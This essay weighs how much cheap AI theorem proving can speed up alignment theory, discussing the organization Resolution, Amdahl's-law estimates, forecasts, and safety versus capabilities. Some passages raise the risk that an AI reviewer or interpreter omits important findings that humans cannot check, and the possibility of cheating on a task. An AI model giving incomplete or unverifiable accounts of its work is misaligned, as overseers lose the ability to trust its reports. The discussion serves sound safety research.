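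A commenter replied that normal science also needs conceptual judgement, and gave the example of two measurements of how long the brain takes to reabsorb a chemical signal, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating the experiments would confirm both numbers. The commenter attributed the difference to a false assumption about what one of the experiments measured. Carlsmith agreed that noticing the false assumption takes conceptual thought, but said that experiments could test the explanation once someone had proposed it.

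The commenter's next point, which is harder to answer, is that a person can usually check an omission that an AI reviewer finds in a paper, but has nothing to check when the reviewer reports that nothing is missing. The same problem arises when a model checks whether a Lean statement matches the original, or whether a safety theorem matches the world. Carlsmith replied that this difficulty affects AI research of every kind, so it gives no special reason for pessimism about alignment. He may be right, but developers in other fields can more often safely find out later what the reviewer missed.

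### Proof as a filter

Resolution intends to automate alignment research on a large scale, and it sees theory as part of the answer to such worries. Two of its founders, Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, wrote the warning about safety assessments with Bowkis and Buhl. Resolution argues that agents will produce far more ideas than anyone can follow up, and that proofs help people choose between them. It says that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" and that even an incomplete one is worth hundreds. Experiments then screen the remaining ideas, so a false lead has to pass two very different tests.

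A second test is valuable, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose agents propose 1,000 safety methods, of which 10 would work. If a proof in a simple model rules out 95% of the bad ones, about 50 bad methods remain along with the 10 good ones, so each remaining method has a 17% chance of being good. If experiments then rule out 90% of those 50 bad methods, five remain, and the chance rises to 67%.

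This works only if the two tests fail for different reasons. Suppose a theorem about a method assumes an overseer who almost never errs, and the experiments use careful experts as overseers. Any method that works only with excellent overseers will pass both tests, so the experiments will add little. Theory can help here if researchers identify the theorem's assumptions and design experiments that violate them. For the off-switch game, the obvious experiment is to make the human less reliable and see when the machine stops deferring.

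A filter of this kind is more useful for rejecting ideas than for approving them. If a method fails in a simple model with a perfect overseer, there is usually little reason to expect it to work with a real one, and a prover that quickly finds the counterexample saves months of experiments. Success in the simple model is much weaker evidence. Resolution says its theories and proofs will be "toy", and that even after a formal proof, more experiments could always add confidence. It does not expect to prove guarantees for neural networks themselves, but hopes to prove them under assumptions about training and then bring actual training as close to those assumptions as it can. It also says automation may not work in time, even with honest agents, because work that relies on research taste will contain some mistakes that are very hard to catch.

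## How much cheap proofs would speed up alignment theory

Cheap proofs speed up only the part of research that consists of proving things. Suppose that proving takes a share $p$ of a theorist's time and that AI makes it $k$ times faster. A project that used to take one year then takes $(1-p) + p/k$ years, so the whole project speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/k}.$$

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains when only part of it can run on extra processors. Here is the factor for some invented values of $p$ and $k$:

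| Share of time spent proving | Proofs 2 times faster | Proofs 10 times faster | Free proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |

If proving takes 30% of a project's time, even instant proofs would make the project only about 1.4 times faster, and proving ten times faster would give nearly the same speedup.

Nobody has measured $p$, the share of research time spent on proving, for alignment theory, and its value depends on what counts as proving. The central proof about logical induction took one day out of more than two years. If we count only that day, instant proofs would have saved almost no time. If we also count the months spent on the early convergence question and the Benford test, $p$ is perhaps a third, and the speed-up would be 1.5 times.

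The time a step takes is also a poor measure of how much it contributes. David Bessis made his name by proving a classical conjecture about reflection groups, using a definition from his unpublished preprint as the "magic ingredient". He thinks he was a much better mathematician when he wrote the definition than when he proved the conjecture.

### Definitions as a series of trials

Theorists usually propose a definition, work out what follows from it, find something wrong and try again. Suppose the twentieth attempt succeeds, and testing each one by proof takes four weeks. The total then depends heavily on how long it takes to think of something to test (these numbers are also only illustrative):

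| Time to propose a definition | 20 trials now | 20 trials with free proofs | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 100 weeks | 20 weeks | 5 |
| 10 weeks | 280 weeks | 200 weeks | 1.4 |

Condensation is probably closer to the first row and counterfactuals to the second.

Instant tests would also change what people try. Suppose a careful proposal takes ten weeks and has a 1 in 20 chance of being right, while a rough guess takes one week and has a 1 in 100 chance. If each test takes four weeks, finding a right answer takes 280 weeks on average with careful proposals and 500 with rough guesses, so careful proposals are faster. If tests took no time, careful proposals would need 200 weeks and rough guesses only 100. Amdahl's law gives the speed-up for a theorist who sticks to one method, with $p$ equal to 4/14 for careful proposals and 4/5 for rough guesses. But a theorist who switches from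 careful proposals to rough guesses goes from 280 weeks to 100, which is a speed-up of 2.8 instead of 1.4.

A commenter on Hilton's *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* makes a similar argument about industry. Some engineers may build and test prototypes only because it is cheaper than hiring a mathematician and waiting ten years. If stating a problem formally were enough to get it solved, they could go through dozens of designs a day, and new ways of working might appear.

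The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) is a nonprofit founded by researchers from cryptography and other fields who want to define safety properties precisely and then design systems that have them. It expects definitions and constructions to develop together, as they do in cryptography, where a new protocol may reveal the right concept and an impossibility result may force people to restate the problem. Faster proofs would bring new protocols and impossibility results sooner.

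Easier proofs don't help if nobody thinks of the right idea. If there is only a 40% chance that anyone working on counterfactuals will think of the right definition, even effortless tests that eliminate every bad definition cannot raise the chance of success above 40%. Another commenter on Hilton's post has the impression from mathematicians that their main bottleneck is new ideas, or "what do you want to prove?"

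People also have to read what a prover produces. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that OpenAI's large October release of mathematics contained 722 papers, about 45% of which included some Lean code. Three of the papers without any were later retracted because of a sign error. Readers still need to run some tests on AI-written Lean code before relying on it, and in many cases nobody has done so systematically. In the first row of the table above, spending half a week checking each definition would raise the total from 20 weeks to 30 and reduce the speed-up from 5 to 3.3.

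### Three forecasts

The earliest forecast is *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, the December 2024 post that estimated theorists had two or three months to prepare for excellent provers. The student who wrote it thought that for a while, asking good questions would be harder than answering them, and AI systems would still be fairly bad at planning long projects. The student therefore thought each theorist should have a *question bank* ready, so they don't waste the first week or two thinking of what to ask. One reader agreed with the general direction but thought the period could easily last several years.

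The famous conjectures were resolved about 21 months later, not two or three. The delay gave theorists plenty of time to prepare, and the missing Lean definitions that stopped the student's project are a much smaller obstacle now. In November 2026 the company Axiom released a Lean version of the Stacks Project, a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry (Axiom, *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*). The Lean version has about 16 million lines.

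AI can also generate a thousand questions in an afternoon, so a long list is no longer worth much in itself. It would be more useful for a researcher to write down how a yes or a no to each question would change what they do. In 2025, a commenter asked Hilton's readers a similar question about how they would improve things with a machine that could prove almost anything for \$1 a query.

The student also expected good provers to arrive before agents that could manage long projects, but the two arrived together. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came from thousands of agents working for days.

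Hilton was more cautious about dates. In 2025 he considered it a serious possibility that AI would become vastly superhuman at mathematics between about 2029 and 2033. By this he meant a system that could formally prove or disprove, within a couple of hours, anything a human mathematician could settle in ten years. He thought that, besides scale, developers needed a way to generate varied problems of gradually increasing difficulty and reliable translation into formal language. Most office work would take longer to automate because it lacks easy, automatic checks, and developers might need years to collect data from long real-world tasks.

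AI passed Hilton's threshold for difficulty well before 2029 by proving the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove for far longer than ten years. It has not clearly passed the threshold for speed or reliability, because that proof took months of expert guidance. A commenter came closer on timing, having offered to bet on superhuman AI mathematicians by the end of 2026 at a probability of at least 50%.

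Hilton also expected AI to speed up mathematical alignment research significantly, but thought "philosophical hurdles" might remain. That prediction has held up well so far. AI systems have settled problems that were open for a century, while ARC still has no definition of "mechanistic" and nobody has a good definition of counterfactuals.

Yudhister Kumar made the most specific of the three forecasts, predicting in May 2026 that by the first quarter of 2027 an OpenAI model would resolve almost any well-specified mathematical problem more efficiently than almost any human expert. After the proofs of September and November, this looks about right.

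### Whether mathematics is still ahead of AI research

Kumar's argument also depends on AI's ability in mathematics staying ahead of its ability to do AI research. If it does, there will be a period when rigorous verification of what models do can improve faster than developers can make the models more powerful. Kumar cited forecasts from the AI Futures Project with median dates of June 2028 for an automated coder and December 2028 for a superhuman AI researcher. That would leave theorists between one and two years.

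Mathematics still seems to be ahead, but AI research is catching up. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, describes a coding model that one researcher at the startup Mirendil built from scratch in three and a half months, with less than \$10 million of computing. Clark thinks this would have taken a team of ten or more a year earlier. He also reports progress on ProgramBench, a benchmark in which an AI system has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a compiled copy. In May 2026, the best model fully rebuilt none of the 200 programs. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had fully rebuilt 18.5% of the programs, and it passed more than 95% of the tests for 70.5% of them.

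AI agents at Anthropic had already beaten experienced researchers at reducing alignment failures that a program can measure. Much of AI research can be scored this way, so the kind of training that produced strong provers should work there too. A commenter on Hilton's post also expected this, and thought that AI systems that were superhuman at everything easy to check would greatly speed up AI research. Automating research engineering alone, in the commenter's view, might triple its pace. Hilton had deliberately left the effect of AI on the speed of AI research out of his forecast.

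Forecasters disagree about how long the gap will last. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, expects superintelligence in 2027. Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, and he sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. These forecasts are of different events, but they give some idea of the range.

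If theorists have one year, a speed-up of 5 gives them five years of ordinary progress, and a speed-up of 1.4 gives them about 17 months. If they have fourteen years, the same speed-ups give them 70 years of progress and about 20. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen gives a very rough idea of how much they need in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*. He thinks three times all the alignment research of the past two decades would not even come close to solving alignment. Reaching that amount would take another 40 years at the average past pace, so theorists would need both the long period and the large speed-up to reach it, and he expects even that to fall far short of a solution. The field has grown, so a year of work now produces more than an average past year, but probably not enough more for theorists to reach that amount in one year, even with the larger speed-up.

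In *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, Josh Snider (2026) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the Riemann proof. He is responding to people who took it as a bad sign, reasoning that models able to make such leaps in mathematics will soon make them in AI research. Snider agrees that powerful AI is coming soon, but he thinks it is lucky that models became superhuman at research before they could act independently in the wider world, and that Claude worked hard on the problem without cheating or giving up. A model like that might be able to do the same for alignment research, for example by working through the billions of features inside a neural network.

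The comparison is imperfect because nobody had to trust Claude's account of the Riemann proof, which Lean checked. Researchers who asked a model to explain billions of features would have no such check on whether it had explained the important ones. A commenter adds that the news is excellent if alignment is about as hard as the Riemann hypothesis, but that if alignment is much harder than proving P ≠ NP, the same models could speed up the development of more powerful AI while making little lasting progress on alignment.

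Some people who doubt current approaches to alignment also hope that AI will find the missing ideas. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and that the hope is for AI systems to work out a solution during an intelligence explosion. AI would then have to help with every stage of theory, including definitions.

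### Resolution's attempt

In May 2026 Kumar complained that practically nobody was building the tools to turn more than \$100 million of computing into mathematics useful for safety. Resolution, which launched that year as Sequent, now intends to do something very similar. It has a grant of up to \$160 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, of which \$108 million is the base grant and \$52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs. The grant process took six weeks from the first conversation. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* notes that Resolution had nearly 30 staff by the summer. At its launch it was aiming for 40 to 80 within two years.

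Resolution plans for people and AI agents to develop theory together. It expects this to look more like ordinary programming with AI, in which a person and a model take turns improving one large object, than like AI companies' work on the Erdős problems. Those companies build the system first and then leave it to work through a long list of well-defined questions. Much of Resolution's work is mundane, such as writing good instructions for coding agents and having one company's model check the work of another's.

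People will supply most of the research taste at first. Resolution compares this to giving a successful young professor a bigger laboratory, so that one person's good judgement guides more work. It also proposes recording its experts' decisions as data that could teach models better judgement. Help with these decisions could matter a great deal. If choosing and defining problems takes 70% of the time, halving that time makes the research 1.5 times as fast, a slightly larger gain than making every proof instant.

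Resolution also hopes to gain by putting different kinds of theorists in one organization. For example, ARC's work on heuristic arguments has produced conjectures in complexity theory that people from other parts of that field may be able to settle. If superintelligence is a few years away, organizations that exchange ideas only every six months would have few chances to help each other like this.

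An early result concerns *resolution of singularities*, a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka published in 1964 and on which singular learning theory depends. It helps in calculating the learning coefficient $\lambda$, which describes how much room there is for parameter settings that fit the data well. Near an awkward point, such as one where two lines of perfect settings cross, this can be hard to work out directly. Hironaka's theorem guarantees new coordinates in which the error is, near any point, a product of powers of the coordinates times something that is never zero. If a coordinate $u$ appears in the error as $u^{2k}$, and the change of coordinates stretches volume in proportion to $|u|^h$, then $u$ contributes

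$$\frac{h+1}{2k},$$

and $\lambda$ is the smallest of these contributions.

For the bowl-shaped error $a^2+b^2$, we can set $a = u$ and $b = uv$. The error becomes $u^2(1+v^2)$ and volume stretches by a factor of $|u|$, so $k = 1$, $h = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$. The error $a^2b^2$ is already a product of powers and needs no new coordinates, so $k = 1$, $h = 0$ and $\lambda = 1/2$. Suitable coordinates are easy to find in these examples but can be very hard to find when there are many parameters, and Hironaka's proof is long and difficult.

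Resolution had AI agents write a proof of the theorem in Lean. According to Clark, one researcher first worked with agents on two plans, a readable outline and a 112-page version that divided the argument into small steps. A managing agent then assigned the steps to other agents, which worked out the mathematics, wrote Lean or checked that the project was on track. The work took about a week, cost an estimated \$135,000 and produced about 600,000 lines of code. Resolution says it has already used the result to extend parts of singular learning theory, and hopes that understanding sampling better will help it control how models learn.

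The project is valuable because agents can now build on the theorem and have Lean check the results. It did not answer an open question, since people had known for six decades that the theorem was true. The base grant would pay for 800 such projects at \$135,000 each if Resolution had no other costs, but choosing 800 theorems worth formalizing looks much harder than paying for the work.

On December 6, Bhatt and Kollár (2026), in *Resolutions*, released an anonymous sender's 4.5-million-line Lean proof of resolution of singularities in positive and mixed characteristic. In positive characteristic, adding 1 to itself enough times gives 0, and Hironaka's 1964 proof does not apply. The new proof is a far greater mathematical achievement than formalizing Hironaka's theorem, but it has no obvious use in singular learning theory, which deals with real numbers.

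Resolution's agent foundations team will be a harder test of the plan, and the team is unsure how much AI will help it. It includes people who developed logical induction and condensation, as well as Kaarel Hänni, who is sceptical about solving stated problems. According to Gillen, one of its projects is to find better foundations for game theory, which already has standard definitions to start from. Another is about trust and legitimacy, where much of the work will probably be deciding what those words should mean.

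Gillen also thinks that this work, like most AI safety research, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and gives higher priority to delaying or stopping the race to build it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who debated Geoffrey Irving of Resolution in August 2026, suspects that neither current human institutions nor anything much like them could align superintelligence. Irving signalled strong disagreement (gustaf 2026, *Transcript*).

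### Whether better provers help safety more than capabilities

Kosoy argued in 2024 that proof assistants were a relatively safe way to use AI progress for alignment. AI capabilities were not advancing mainly through new theorems, so a better prover would help agent foundations much more than it would help AI developers. If theorems did start to drive progress, Kosoy thought that would be great news in itself, because it would mean people finally understood something about what they were building.

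The main objection was that the methods would spread to general models, because someone who made a breakthrough in proof assistants would be extremely valuable to any company building general models. The work might also require so much computing power that only such a company could do it. Kosoy replied that a responsible group could offer the prover only as a service, perhaps to selected people.

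The objection has grown stronger because general models from the large AI companies have overtaken specialized provers. The systems that prove theorems for alignment researchers are now much the same as the ones that write code for AI developers. Kosoy's argument about a separate, secretive project may still be correct, but it does not describe how provers were built. Hilton pointed out that companies had strong incentives to pursue superhuman mathematics whatever alignment researchers did. He had only a mild preference for working on it over other capabilities work, based partly on its defensive uses, such as proving that software is correct.

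Since alignment researchers now have strong provers anyway, it matters more who gains most from using them. Kumar argues that guarantees are most valuable if alignment turns out to be hard, and that AI has just made them easier to obtain. Another argument from the same discussion supports this. Developers can make AI more capable by trying many things and keeping whatever works, without knowing why it works. Safety may require something that works every time, including the first time it matters, and trial and error is a poor way to get that.

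Some of Kumar's readers doubted that theory so clearly helps safety more than capabilities. One asked for an example of a theoretical framework that was more useful for safety. The best evidence for Kumar's view is that theory has contributed little to deep learning in the past twenty years, with rare exceptions like a method for transferring training settings from small models to large ones. Another participant replied that much of this theory just isn't useful for capabilities yet. A full understanding of singular learning theory, for example, might lead to training methods that find good solutions much faster.

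In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) gives another reason to prefer theory. Automating alignment experiments takes almost the same abilities as automating capabilities research, so he sees little need to speed it up. Conceptual research is harder to automate because there is no reliable signal of progress. Speeding it up also carries some risk, but on balance he favors doing so. He also expects that specifying what experiments should measure will become more valuable once they take little effort to run.

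Theories will probably differ in how much they improve safety relative to capabilities. A good definition of corrigibility would do little to make a model more powerful. A theory that predicts which solutions training favors could help developers avoid unsafe ones, but it could equally help them train stronger models. Resolution works on both kinds of theory. It plans to review each result for possible misuse and then, by default, publish openly and quickly. Gillen's best guess is that Resolution will avoid automation research that might improve general-purpose AI.
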